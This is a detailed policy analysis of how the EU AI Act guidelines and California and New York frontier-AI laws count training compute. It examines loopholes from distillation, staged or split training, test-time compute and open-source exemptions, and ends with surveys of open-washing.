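*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) uses the term "distillation loophole" for accounting that leaves out the teacher model. Its example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model famous for a training budget of about $6 million. DeepSeek produced V3 partly by distilling a stronger reasoning model, R1, and the budget leaves out what R1 cost to train. Casper and colleagues conclude that this made the whole project look far cheaper than it was.

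DeepSeek has since disclosed the missing figure in a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, which put the cost of training R1 at $294,000. Added to V3's budget of $5.58 million, that makes $5.87 million, which still rounds to $6 million. R1 cost so little because DeepSeek made it by further training V3's base model, and V3's budget already covered the expensive pre-training. V3's training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the formula (37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens). Adding 5% for R1 would bring the total to about a third of the EU threshold.

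Casper and colleagues are right that the budget covers only part of the work. DeepSeek said that it excluded earlier research and trial runs, which may have cost much more than R1. V3 also learned from an internal version of R1, which may have cost a different amount from the published version. But V3 is a poor example of a student model that took far less compute to train than its teacher. R1's additional training used about a twentieth as much compute as V3's training, whereas Behemoth, Maverick's teacher, used roughly 23 times as much as Maverick.

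### Other spending that a narrow count misses

A developer can also move compute out of the main training run without using logits. An Epoch AI article, written with contributors to Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, describes the main ways to do this. Google has an interest in how governments count compute, but the article does not call for scrapping thresholds and concludes that compute may still help identify which models deserve scrutiny.

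Synthetic data is the easiest to quantify. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating it with OpenAI's GPT-4o took the equivalent of about 25% of the pre-training compute. Epoch AI calls this a relatively extreme case, but an extra 25% for synthetic data would take a model with 8.5 × 10^24 operations of pre-training over the EU threshold, to 1.06 × 10^25. The compute used by newer methods is harder to count. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, had other models build practice environments for it, with tasks, tools and marking schemes. Models can also sort and improve existing training data, and it isn't obvious how much of that counts as data generation.

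Reward models are separate models that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, so their quality limits what that model can learn. Building one may involve generating and judging millions of answers. OpenAI researchers attributed much of a gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to their reward models and a "universal verifier". Epoch AI doesn't estimate how much compute such models take, so it is hard to say how much is left uncounted when they are excluded.

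Most rules count reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through problems at length, toward the compute total. But like other refinement, it adds more capability than its share of the compute suggests. OpenAI's o1-high scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o, its probable base model. Epoch AI guesses that the additional training used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Some of the gain, however, came from letting o1 think for longer when it answered.

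DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, improved from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition after reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimated that this training used a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. The costs DeepSeek later disclosed suggest the share was only about 5% for the whole of R1. A firm with a model at 9 × 10^24 operations could add 5% more compute for reasoning training and remain under the EU threshold.

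### More computation at the time of use

A model can also make up for less training by using more compute on each request, for example to produce many answers and choose the best. According to estimates used by Pistillo and Villalobos, spending 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on a request can replace about 100 times as much training compute. Performance on most tasks levels off beyond that, but in mathematics and programming it keeps rising, and 100,000 to a million times the usual compute per request can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training compute.

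By that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 operations could, on some questions, perform like one trained with 10^26. But each such answer would cost hundreds of times more to produce, and they accept that this may make the method uneconomic as a way to avoid a threshold. The extra cost would make a mass-market chatbot unviable, though it might not deter someone with a single valuable problem to solve, such as finding a flaw in a widely used program. The thresholds are partly meant to catch that kind of misuse.

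Tools have a similar effect at lower cost, and adding them doesn't change the model's training compute. Epoch AI points to OpenAI's o3, which does significantly better with tools than without, and to Claude Code, which connects Anthropic's models to files and other software so they can do programming work.

### What the EU counts

The EU has the most detailed counting rules. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the broad principle that, for the 10^25 threshold, providers should "account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". But an annex lists compute that providers need not count, including "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation". This exclusion applies whether or not the parent is the same model as the one being assessed, and it does not distinguish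 between a provider's own parent model and someone else's.

Under the Commission's own reading, then, the loophole stays open, because the 5 × 10^25 operations that trained the Incognito teacher do not count toward its student. The law firm DLA Piper reads the guidelines differently. Its *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) advises that distilled and quantised versions must take the original model's compute into account. This is right for quantised versions, which store the original model's parameters with fewer digits, because the annex counts the compute used to train any existing weights that a developer builds into a new model. It would also be right for a student that starts as a cut-down copy of its teacher. But the advice conflicts with the annex when a student starts from scratch and learns only from the teacher's outputs.

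| Compute | Does it count toward the EU's 10^25 line? |
|---|---|
| The student's own training | Yes |
| Training the teacher | No |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Yes, including discarded samples |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training reward models | No |
| Training behind weights reused in the new model | Yes |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | No |
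| Answering users after release | Not listed; the Act's recital covers work before deployment |

Under the rule on synthetic data, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100. If a teacher model with 300 billion active parameters generates 500 billion tokens for a student, that takes 3 × 10^23 operations, or 3% of the EU threshold. If the developer keeps only one token in ten, the teacher must generate ten times as many, and the figure rises to 3 × 10^24, or 30%.

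The annex does not say whether a teacher's logits are synthetic data. The broad principle suggests that the compute used to produce them should count, since the student benefits from them, and this could have added 1.3 × 10^25 operations to Maverick's total. But with codistillation the same operations also trained the teacher, and the annex exempts the teacher's training. A provider could therefore defend a total well below the threshold or one well above it.

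A developer that uses another company's model as a teacher may not know how large that model is, or how many of its answers were discarded before the developer received the data. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), an earlier draft, proposed letting such developers make reasonable estimates and document their method. The final guidelines let any provider use an estimate that it believes is accurate to within 30%. A model honestly estimated at 8 × 10^24 could therefore have taken 1.04 × 10^25.

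The Commission exempts public data because nobody can reliably tell public synthetic text from other public text. But the exemption doesn't depend on who published the data, so a developer could apparently publish text generated by its teacher model and then leave the compute used to generate it out of the count. This would also give the text to its competitors, which should discourage most firms. Casper and colleagues suggest still counting any data that the developer itself released shortly before the project began, for example within six months.

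### When the student is legally the same model

Another part of the guidelines may also cover some student models. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pre-training run, and treats whatever the same provider develops from that run as the same model. It lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. If a student is legally the same model as a teacher above the threshold, the teacher's obligations apply to it, however little compute went into the student itself.

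Under earlier working documents, a provider's own changes would have produced a distinct model once they used more than a third of the relevant compute, but that test no longer seems to apply to the original provider (Clifford Chance, 2025). If a company spends a few weeks shrinking its flagship into a smaller version, the Commission would therefore probably still treat the two as one model. Maverick is a harder case because it went through its own large pre-training run, on 22 trillion tokens, which suggests that it is a separate model with a separate compute count. The rule is even less likely to cover a student model made by another company, because training a new model on an existing model's outputs is not obviously a modification of the existing one.

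Even if a student model's compute is counted separately from its teacher's, the student could have systemic-risk duties, because the Act's definition covers any model whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models, whatever its compute. But a student usually falls a little short of its teacher, so a student of one of the most advanced models will seldom match them. Its provider also wouldn't have to report it, because under the guidelines only the compute figures currently trigger a notice.

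### New York's clause and its repeal

New York tried the opposite approach in the RAISE Act, which, as the legislature passed it in 2025, covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the student's compute cost more than $5 million. The teacher had to have used more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute, but the student had no minimum number of operations. At $10 million to $30 million per 10^25 operations, $5 million buys about 2 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^24 operations, so the clause could have applied to students trained with a twentieth of the main threshold or less. It would have covered the student of an Incognito teacher even if no one ever sold the teacher.

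The objection was that it would catch start-ups, since a young company could raise $5 million in one good funding round and might use it to distill a leading model. But the text's duties fell only on large developers, defined as those that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A company that had spent only $5 million on a single student model would have been far below that.

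More seriously, a start-up using another firm's model as a teacher often cannot find out whether that model took more than 10^26 operations to train. The start-up could be unsure whether its own model was a frontier model and whether its spending on that model counted toward the $100 million. The clause also covered only students of a model above the main threshold, so a student of a student was outside it.

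The March 2026 amendment removed the clause. The counting rule that New York now shares with California does not mention a teacher's training or the generation of synthetic data. A student trained from scratch with 2 × 10^25 operations is therefore not a frontier model in either state, even if its teacher took ten times as many. If the same company trained both, it is still a frontier developer because of the teacher. The student creates no duties under either law for a different company that trained it.

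## Can a training project or a company be divided so that no part crosses the line?

A single firm can't avoid a compute threshold by training a model in two stages, because the EU and California both add its later training to the first run. If a second, independent firm does the later training, it can usually use up to a third of the original compute in the EU without taking on any duties, and apparently almost 10^26 operations in California. A company can't escape California's revenue threshold by moving its AI work into a subsidiary, but the law is less clear about a corporate group that divides the training among its companies. Split transactions in finance and split building projects in environmental law raise the same problem.

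### Two stages at one firm

Suppose a firm trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 operations and later trains it further with 2.5 × 10^24. Each stage is under the EU's 10^25 threshold for systemic-risk duties, but the total is 1.05 × 10^25.

The European Commission treats both stages as one model, because the second builds on the same large pre-training run. Its rule covers all later work by the provider or a contractor working for it, even if an earlier version is already on sale. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm summary, notes that this includes fine-tuning for a specialised use. The model is therefore over the threshold.

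The firm must also estimate its total compute before the large pre-training run and notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate exceeds the threshold. If it decides on the second stage later, the two weeks start once it can reasonably foresee crossing the threshold, so a firm that starts below the threshold has to keep tracking its compute throughout the model's life. But because the Commission allows a 30% margin of error, an honest estimate could fall slightly under the threshold when the true total is 5% over it.

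If a firm adds the second stage after release, its one remaining legal argument is that the Act's recital on counting compute refers to activities meant to improve a model "prior to deployment", which, read literally, leaves out later training. The Commission counts such training anyway, and only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the point.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is clearer because it counts a developer's later training even after release. If every figure in the example were ten times larger, the firm would have used 1.05 × 10^26 operations and have a frontier model.

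A developer can also enlarge an old model through model expansion, which copies a small model's trained parameters into part of a larger one. The larger model then learns faster than it would from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos collected experiments in which this saved between 20% and 76% of the compute. The 76% figure comes from an image-recognition model, and the savings for language models ranged from about 22% to 60%. In one experiment, expanded models matched ordinary ones with about half the compute, and training the small starting model took 1% of the total.

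They propose lower thresholds for expanded models: 5 × 10^25 in the United States and 5 × 10^24 in the EU, or 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24 to allow for the largest saving. These figures come mostly from models that are tiny by current standards, so the savings may not hold near a legal threshold. The EU's rule on reused weights already stops a developer from hiding the first stage, but expansion still makes training more efficient. If it halves the compute needed, a model with a full count of 9 × 10^24 performs like an ordinary one at 1.8 × 10^25. That is a reason to review the general threshold rather than set a special one for expansion, because other techniques would soon need their own thresholds too.

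### An outside firm continues the training

Now suppose the original developer publishes its base model and an unrelated firm adds the 2.5 × 10^24 operations. The EU's line for modifiers is a third of the original compute, here 2.67 × 10^24 operations, so the outside firm stays just under it and does not become a provider. The original developer is responsible for its own model, which took 8 × 10^24 operations. The finished model took 1.05 × 10^25 operations, the same as before, but neither firm has systemic-risk duties for it.

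This gap is narrow with only two firms. The base model has to use less than 10^25, and adding a third more compute has to bring the total above 10^25, so the base must be between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25. The largest model that could avoid the threshold rule this way would have taken about 1.33 × 10^25.

An outside firm's obligations increase sharply if it modifies a model using more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the firm uses another 2.8 × 10^24, the firm becomes a provider and must count both amounts. The total is 1.08 × 10^25, which is high enough for the law to presume systemic risk. The Commission limits a modifier's ordinary paperwork to the changes it made and the data it added, but sets no such limit on the systemic-risk duties.

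To apply the test, the outside firm has to know or estimate how much compute the original took. Published weights show the number of parameters, and if the developer also discloses the number of training tokens, the firm can estimate the compute with the usual formula. For example, 70 billion parameters and 19 trillion tokens come to about 8 × 10^24. If the firm can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of one of its own thresholds. That is a third of 10^25 for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22, for any other model.

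| Operations the outside firm adds | What it knows about the base | Its limit | Result in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10^24 | The base took 8 × 10^24 | 2.67 × 10^24 | Not a provider |
| 2.8 × 10^24 | The base took 8 × 10^24 | 2.67 × 10^24 | Provider of a model presumed to pose systemic risk |
| 2.5 × 10^24 | It cannot know or estimate the base's compute | 3.3 × 10^22 | Provider, with no way to work out its full total |

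The outside firm is therefore worse off not knowing, because its 2.5 × 10^24 operations are 75 times the substitute limit. This gives it a reason to choose base models whose developers disclose their training data in enough detail. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that a modification can leave both the modifier and the original provider with duties.

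The one-third figure is only an indicator, though. The underlying test, which CMS's *General-purpose AI models* calls the core of the guidance, is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A little reasoning training can do that, as OpenAI's o1 showed. The Commission could therefore argue that a modifier well below that figure has become a provider, but it would have to reconcile this with its own FAQ, which says modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third.

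The Commission chose a relative limit because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. A fixed limit would therefore treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. But the guidelines do not cover a chain of modifiers. If each firm may measure its share against the model it received, three firms in succession could raise a model's training compute from 9.9 × 10^24 to about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP without any of them becoming a provider.

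The firms must be independent. A firm that continues training on the original provider's behalf is part of the same project, and the Commission treats control of the weights as an important factor in deciding whose work a modification is. If several organisations develop a model for a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, or else the consortium itself, depending on the facts. Partners who agree to divide a training run would therefore normally have to count it as a single run.

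An agreement would also save the partners only about €1 million in compliance costs, while publishing the base would give competitors a model that cost far more to train. The gap is most useful to firms that build on published models for ordinary commercial reasons. The Commission expects few of these firms to reach the one-third threshold at present, but more to do so as firms use more compute on modifications. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to delay and simplify rules for high-risk uses, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to who counts as a provider of a model.

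### The wider gap in California

California has no one-third rule. Under SB 53, a person is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to exceed the threshold. If the figures in the example are ten times larger, the finished model took 1.05 × 10^26 operations to train and appears to be a frontier model. But the original developer used only 8 × 10^25 and the outside firm 2.5 × 10^25, so neither seems to be a frontier developer.

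A prosecutor could reply that SB 53 counts the original training run toward the total, whoever paid for it, but the words "the person has used" make that reading difficult. On the more natural reading, two independent firms could each use 9.9 × 10^25 operations on the same model, together almost twice the threshold, and neither would have any duties. The same wording sensibly spares a start-up that lightly fine-tunes someone else's published frontier model.

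According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the state's yearly review of these definitions must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Adding an earlier firm's compute to the total would close the gap, but unless that firm published its figure, it would also make coverage harder to predict, the test more complex, and the result harder to verify.

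California's previous attempt at a frontier AI law, the state Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), had a separate threshold for fine-tuned models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute, and also any model made by fine-tuning one of those with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. The cost condition on fine-tuning was added late, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analyzed a version without it in June 2024. Developers of covered models would also have had to take reasonable care over the risks from some versions with less fine-tuning.

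For a base model trained with 10^26 operations, SB 1047's limit of 3 × 10^25 would have been close to the EU's, which is a third of the base model's compute, or 3.3 × 10^25. For larger base models, SB 1047 would have been much stricter. An outside firm can add up to 1.7 × 10^26 operations to a base of 5 × 10^26 before the EU considers it a provider, while SB 1047's limit would have stayed at 3 × 10^25.

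The bill would not have applied to the outside firm in the example, because the base model, at 8 × 10^25, was not a covered model and the fine-tuning threshold applied only to covered models. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that later training on a smaller base would not have counted at all, but that may be too broad where a single firm did both stages. The bill defined fine-tuning as further training of a model already covered, so further training of a smaller model could have counted as ordinary training toward the 10^26 threshold.

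### A lower line at 15%

Pistillo and Villalobos wanted regulators to count fine-tuning toward the threshold only if it used more than 15% of the compute used to train the original model, whether in a single run or in several added together. They were writing about President Biden's executive order, which did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. They thought counting all fine-tuning would be impractical because it is very common and most of it is small. Hugging Face alone listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. They therefore looked for the smallest amount of extra training that would reliably improve a model, and treated anything above it as retraining, even if it was called fine-tuning.

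They took their figure from the 2022 Chinchilla paper, in which DeepMind researchers measured how prediction error falls as compute grows. The error varied by about 1% for reasons unrelated to compute, so an improvement had to be about 2% before they could be 95% sure it was real. They used a scaling law of the form:

error ∝ compute^(−0.15)

Reducing the error to 98% of its old value requires 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144, times as much compute. That is a 14.4% increase, which they rounded up to 15%.

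The arithmetic is right, but the formula is a simplification. In the Chinchilla law, the exponent of about 0.15 applies only to the part of the error that more training can remove. The rest is a floor that no amount of training can lower, and for large models it makes up most of the error. Cutting the total error by 2% would therefore take much more than 14.4% extra compute.

A small change in average error is also a poor guide to what fine-tuning does. The scaling law describes more general training, while fine-tuning concentrates on selected skills and can improve them greatly with little compute. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that drastically improved performance on particular tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. The reasoning training behind o1 would probably have fallen below their 15% threshold as well. The threshold is best treated as a convenient way to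 ignore small modifications rather than as the point where new capabilities begin.

They also state, incorrectly, that with a 15% line, models developed with 1.5 × 10^25 operations would fall within the American threshold of 10^26. Fine-tuning such a model with 15% more compute brings its total to only 1.7 × 10^25. The smallest base that 15% more training could carry over the threshold is about 8.7 × 10^25. They may have confused the amount of fine-tuning with the size of the base, since 1.5 × 10^25 is 15% of 10^26. The mistake doesn't weaken their argument that enforcement would be manageable, because the rule would reach fewer developers than they thought.

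In the EU example, a 15% line would be stricter on the outside firm. Its 2.5 × 10^24 operations are 31% of the base, so they would count and the total would exceed 10^25. But it would be more lenient than current EU practice toward a single firm. A provider that adds 1.2 × 10^24 operations to its own base of 9 × 10^24 is over the threshold today, at 1.02 × 10^25. Under the proposal, the added operations would not count because they are only 13% of the base.

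### Published models as free starting points

Casper and colleagues would let developers leave out of their totals the compute that others used to make open models and data they obtain for free. One reason is that records of how these resources were made are often too poor for anyone to work out the compute. The other is that everyone already has access to the capabilities of an open model, so counting only what a developer adds to them keeps the focus on the developer's own contribution.

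Without an exception, a firm could publish its half-finished model, download it again and leave the first stage out of the count. Their six-month rule for data that a developer has released itself also covers models, so it prevents this for six months. In the example, a firm that published its base in January and resumed training in March would count 1.05 × 10^25. If it waited until September, it would count only 2.5 × 10^24. But it would lose eight months, during which competitors could use the base too, so few firms would do this just to avoid a rule. Under the Commission's approach, the provider's later work stays part of the same model however long it waits.

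Casper and colleagues also define a developer to include several legal entities in a formal partnership, so two firms with a contract that passed a published model between them could not each count only their own share. The definition would not cover firms that coordinate informally. SB 1047 would have gone further, because it defined a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert", with no mention of a contract. SB 53's definitions have no equivalent.

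### Companies in the same group

A developer can't avoid the revenue threshold in California's SB 53 by moving revenue to another company in its group, because the law counts affiliates' revenue too. If a group earning $10 billion a year puts its frontier model in a subsidiary with revenue of $20 million, the subsidiary is still a large frontier developer, even if the parent controls it through other companies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reports that legislators raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns, but because of the affiliate rule, the higher threshold helps only groups whose combined revenue doesn't exceed it.

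Affiliation under SB 53 depends on control, which the law does not define. A start-up that takes billions from a large technology company does not have to add the investor's revenue to its own if the investor doesn't control it. Large minority investments, exclusive cloud contracts and board seats could all lead to disputes over whether an investor has control.

SB 53 does not apply the affiliate rule to compute. If one subsidiary trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations and its sister company adds 2.5 × 10^25, the group has used more than 10^26 operations, but neither company has. The revenue test would not cover either company, because it applies only to companies that are already frontier developers. A court might still find that one subsidiary was working for the other, or that the parent had trained the model through both. But the legislature wrote "together with its affiliates"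 into the revenue test and left it out of the compute test, which helps a company argue for separate totals.

In the EU, the same arrangement would probably fail. The one-third rule protects only a modifier that is distinct from the original provider and not acting on its behalf. Two subsidiaries that share managers, chips and a development plan would struggle to meet that test, particularly if the parent controls the weights. But the guidelines on modifiers do not mention corporate groups, so the Commission would have to prove the connection from the facts.

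SB 1047 would have required courts to disregard corporate formalities and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had deliberately and unreasonably arranged their structure to avoid liability, and if that structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages. This clause would have helped the state collect from a rich parent company when a subsidiary with no assets had broken the law. It would not have brought a model under the law, so a group that divided its training would have had more to fear from the bill's definition of "person", which included a group acting in concert.

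## Can partial disclosure earn an open-source exemption?

A developer can qualify for the EU's open-source exemption while keeping its training data, training code and test results private. It has to publish the model's weights and some information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and pass on the model for free. The exemption removes three paperwork duties, but only if the model is below the systemic-risk tier. This relief is too small to persuade a firm to give away a model it could sell, but a firm that already planned to publish the weights has to do almost nothing more to get it.

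### The parts of an open release

For ordinary software, openness mostly means publishing the source code under a suitable licence. A language model has more parts, and a developer can publish some and withhold others. The weights are enough to run the model, but nobody can tell from them how the developer made it. The architecture is the design that the weights fit into. To rebuild the model, another laboratory would also need the training code and data, including the fine-tuning examples. Documentation ranges from a model card, which is a short description of what the model does and where it fails, to a full scientific paper. The licence sets the terms on which others may use all of this.

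The EU exemption requires only some of these parts. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the developer must publish the weights, information on the architecture, and information on use. The usage information must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what another firm needs to build the model into a product.

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks for more in the definition of open-source AI it released in October 2024. The guide *open source ai discovery* describes this definition as an effort to set clear standards for the term.

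| Part of a release | EU exemption | Open Source Initiative's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Required | Required |
| Architecture | Information required | Required, through the code |
| Capabilities, limitations and instructions for use | Required | No separate requirement |
| Training code | Not required | Required in full |
| Training data | Only the public summary that every provider owes | A description detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, and a list of where to get any data that others can obtain |
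| Licence | Free use, with narrow safety limits allowed | Free use for any purpose |

The Initiative tested its definition on existing models. OLMo, Pythia and Amber, all from research groups, passed. Llama 2 and Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, failed. Yet Mistral released Mixtral under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that almost certainly meets the EU's licensing requirement.

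Even the Initiative's definition does not require developers to release data they cannot legally share. Some members of the open-source community think it should have gone further. For example, juliaferraioli started a thread on the Initiative's forum titled *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*.

### What the exemption is worth

The exemption removes three of the five duties on general-purpose models: keeping a technical file for the AI Office, providing documents to firms that build on the model and, for foreign developers, appointing an EU representative. According to the European Commission, the technical file covers the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption. The documents for other firms include the type and origin of the training data and how the developer curated it.

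The developer still has two duties, which are to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including by respecting rightsholders' opt-outs from data mining, and to publish a summary of its training content. According to the European Commission's FAQ, an open release does not necessarily reveal what data went into the model or whether the developer respected copyright. These are the duties that a developer with legally doubtful training data would probably most want to avoid.

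The Future Society's 2023 estimate allowed €360,000 for documentation and quality management at 10^25 FLOP, which is a generous ceiling for what the exemption saves a developer. At the price assumed earlier for the two firms near the EU line, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations costs €27 million, so the exemption is worth at most 1.3% of the compute bill. The actual saving is smaller because what a developer must publish to qualify overlaps with the documents it would have given to other firms. A developer that could have sold the model also loses far more than it saves, since any cloud company can now offer access to the model without paying the developer. The AI Office has to keep the technical file confidential, so a secretive firm that used the exemption would have to publish information to avoid a disclosure that would have stayed private.

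The missing file matters more for the compute thresholds than the money does. The AI Office would normally find the model's training compute there, along with an account of how the developer trained it, including any much larger teacher model. The Office can still request this information if it has a reason to look, and the Commission's template for the public summary covers synthetic data from other models. But a foreign developer with no representative in the EU is harder to reach.

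A systemic-risk model such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gets none of this relief, whatever its licence.

### Which licences qualify

The Act refers to a "free and open-source licence" without defining one. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) noted that the legal overlap with open-source software was unclear, and *Red Teaming AI Policy* warned that the lack of a definition could encourage developers to claim the exemption while using restrictive licences and sign-up forms. The Commission's guidelines, published a month after that warning, supplied much of the missing definition.

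They require four rights, and a licence that lacks any one of them fails. Anyone must be able to obtain the model without paying, use it, modify it, and distribute it or a modified version. The developer may insist on credit, or require others to share their versions on the same terms. It may verify users' identities for safety, but not in a way that unfairly discriminates, for instance by country of origin. (A licence that shuts out EU users would therefore have trouble qualifying.)

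| Model | Terms | Does the licence qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MIT, another standard software licence | Yes |
| Kimi K2 | MIT, plus a duty on very large users to display the model's name | Probably |
| BLOOM | Free use, with a list of banned uses | Unclear |
| Llama 3 8B | Separate licence for companies with more than 700 million monthly users | No |
| Command A | Non-commercial use only | No |

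The clearest practical advice comes from Hugging Face's *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), written with the Linux Foundation and Mozilla, according to MLex (2025). All three promote open development, but they do not interpret the exemption too broadly. They expect the Apache 2.0 and MIT licences to qualify, but class OLMo 2 as only partly exempt and Llama 3 8B as not exempt.

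Llama's user cap affects only a few of the world's largest companies, but under the guidelines such a cap disqualifies a model from the exemption. With 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 operations by the usual formula, well within the range where the exemption is available. To qualify, Meta would have had to drop both the cap and a clause that barred people from using Llama 3's output to improve other language models. Those terms keep rivals from building on Meta's work, and they are probably worth more to the company than the reduced paperwork that comes with the exemption.

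Kimi K2's licence shows how fine the distinction can be. A company with over 100 million monthly users, or over $20 million in monthly revenue, must display "Kimi K2" in its product. Like Llama's cap, this condition depends on a company's scale, but it only requires credit, which the guidelines allow, and no company has to ask for permission.

Bans on harmful uses are the hardest to judge. Under the guidelines, a licence must generally permit use for any purpose, but it may include proportionate, objective restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights. BLOOM, a model built by a large international research collaboration, comes with a Responsible AI Licence that bars users from generating content without clearly disclosing that a machine wrote it. The Commission could find this clause too broad because it covers even harmless text, such as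 a shopping list. The clause also does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition.

Research-only terms also fail to earn the exemption, because they deny commercial users the right to use the model. For example, anyone can download the weights of Cohere's Command A, but commercial users need an agreement with the company. The Act does not apply to models built and put into service solely for scientific research, but a company that offers free academic use in order to sell commercial licences would struggle to show that research is its sole purpose.

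### Free weights beside a paid product

The exemption also requires that the developer not charge for the model, directly or indirectly. The Commission treats a developer as charging if the model does not work without a support contract, or if users can reach it only through the developer's own website and that site charges for access or carries paid advertising. It also counts personal data as payment, unless the developer collects it strictly for security. A developer could therefore lose the exemption by using a download form that feeds a marketing database, even though users pay no money.

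Optional paid services are allowed. DeepSeek lets anyone download R1 and also sells access to it through its own servers. Customers can run the weights elsewhere instead of paying DeepSeek, so the paid service should not affect the exemption. But free weights may be of little use to most firms if the model is very large. *Red Teaming AI Policy* suggests that a developer could publish a model that most firms lack the hardware to run. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, which at one byte each take up a terabyte, enough to fill thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. However, other cloud companies can buy the chips and rent out the model by the request, so high hardware requirements are a weak way to keep a published model to oneself.

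The guidelines also allow a developer to sell a premium version with advanced features alongside the free one. OpenAI did something similar in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models under the Apache 2.0 license, in the same week as its closed flagship model, GPT-5. The exemption applies to each model separately, so an open model can qualify even if its developer's main products do not.

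A small model cut down from a flagship model with systemic risk would lose the open-source exemption, because the Commission treats the two as one model. But if the small model is distilled from the flagship and counts as a separate model, a company could sell the flagship, publish the small model's weights, and keep no technical documentation on the small model.

A false claim to the exemption is easier to detect than a false compute total, because anyone can read a licence. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, and now expects providers to have their documentation ready and a representative in place. His firm represents AI providers in the EU, so he has an interest in urging them to prepare, but he also saw the requests himself. The Office has also opened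 a reporting channel for downstream firms, where a company that never received the documents it was due can complain.

A provider that wrongly relied on the exemption would breach all three duties, but it might not be fined straight away. The AI Office has mostly worked through technical discussions with companies and plans to use its formal powers where these fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. A provider could also fix its licence quickly by removing a clause.

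### How open are the models that claim to be?

Critics call it open-washing when a company advertises a model as open source but withholds most of what went into it. *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure this. It examined 40 text generators and six image generators whose makers described them as open, with ChatGPT and DALL-E as closed reference points.

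They judged each system on 14 features, including training data, weights, code, scientific papers and licence, and linked each judgement to public evidence. An open feature scored one point, a partly open one half a point and a closed one nothing. OLMo, BloomZ (a version of BLOOM tuned to follow instructions) and AmberChat scored close to the maximum. Roughly the bottom third of the text generators offered little beyond their weights. Meta, Google, Cohere, Microsoft and Mistral all ranked low. Among the image generators, only Stable Diffusion stood out as open.

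Comparing BloomZ with Llama 2 shows what the scores mean in practice. BloomZ's makers published their training code and documented their data in detail, while Meta published scripts for running Llama 2 and described the data as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". Liesenfeld and Dingemanse conclude that Llama 2 was open-weight at best, and OpenUK's *AI Openness* (2026) likewise calls it "never open source".

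Almost half of the text generators would have counted as open if published weights were enough, but only a handful would have passed a test of openness about instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse attribute companies' silence about their training data to a wish to avoid legal and scientific scrutiny. That is plausible, since companies faced copyright claims over this data, but ordinary commercial secrecy would produce the same silence. The survey also appeared more than a year before the EU's duties for these models began. It shows that companies were already claiming to be open with little basis, but not that the exemption caused this.

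The survey's successor is the European Open Source AI Index, which Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) launched to track 15 features of each model. Its August 2026 edition ranks about 120 text and speech models. YuLan-Mini, Apertus, BLOOMZ and OLMo lead the list, and Llama 3, Qwen, Command A and Grok 2 are near the bottom. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* describes a second ranking, which also scores a model's availability separately from the transparency of its data and methods.

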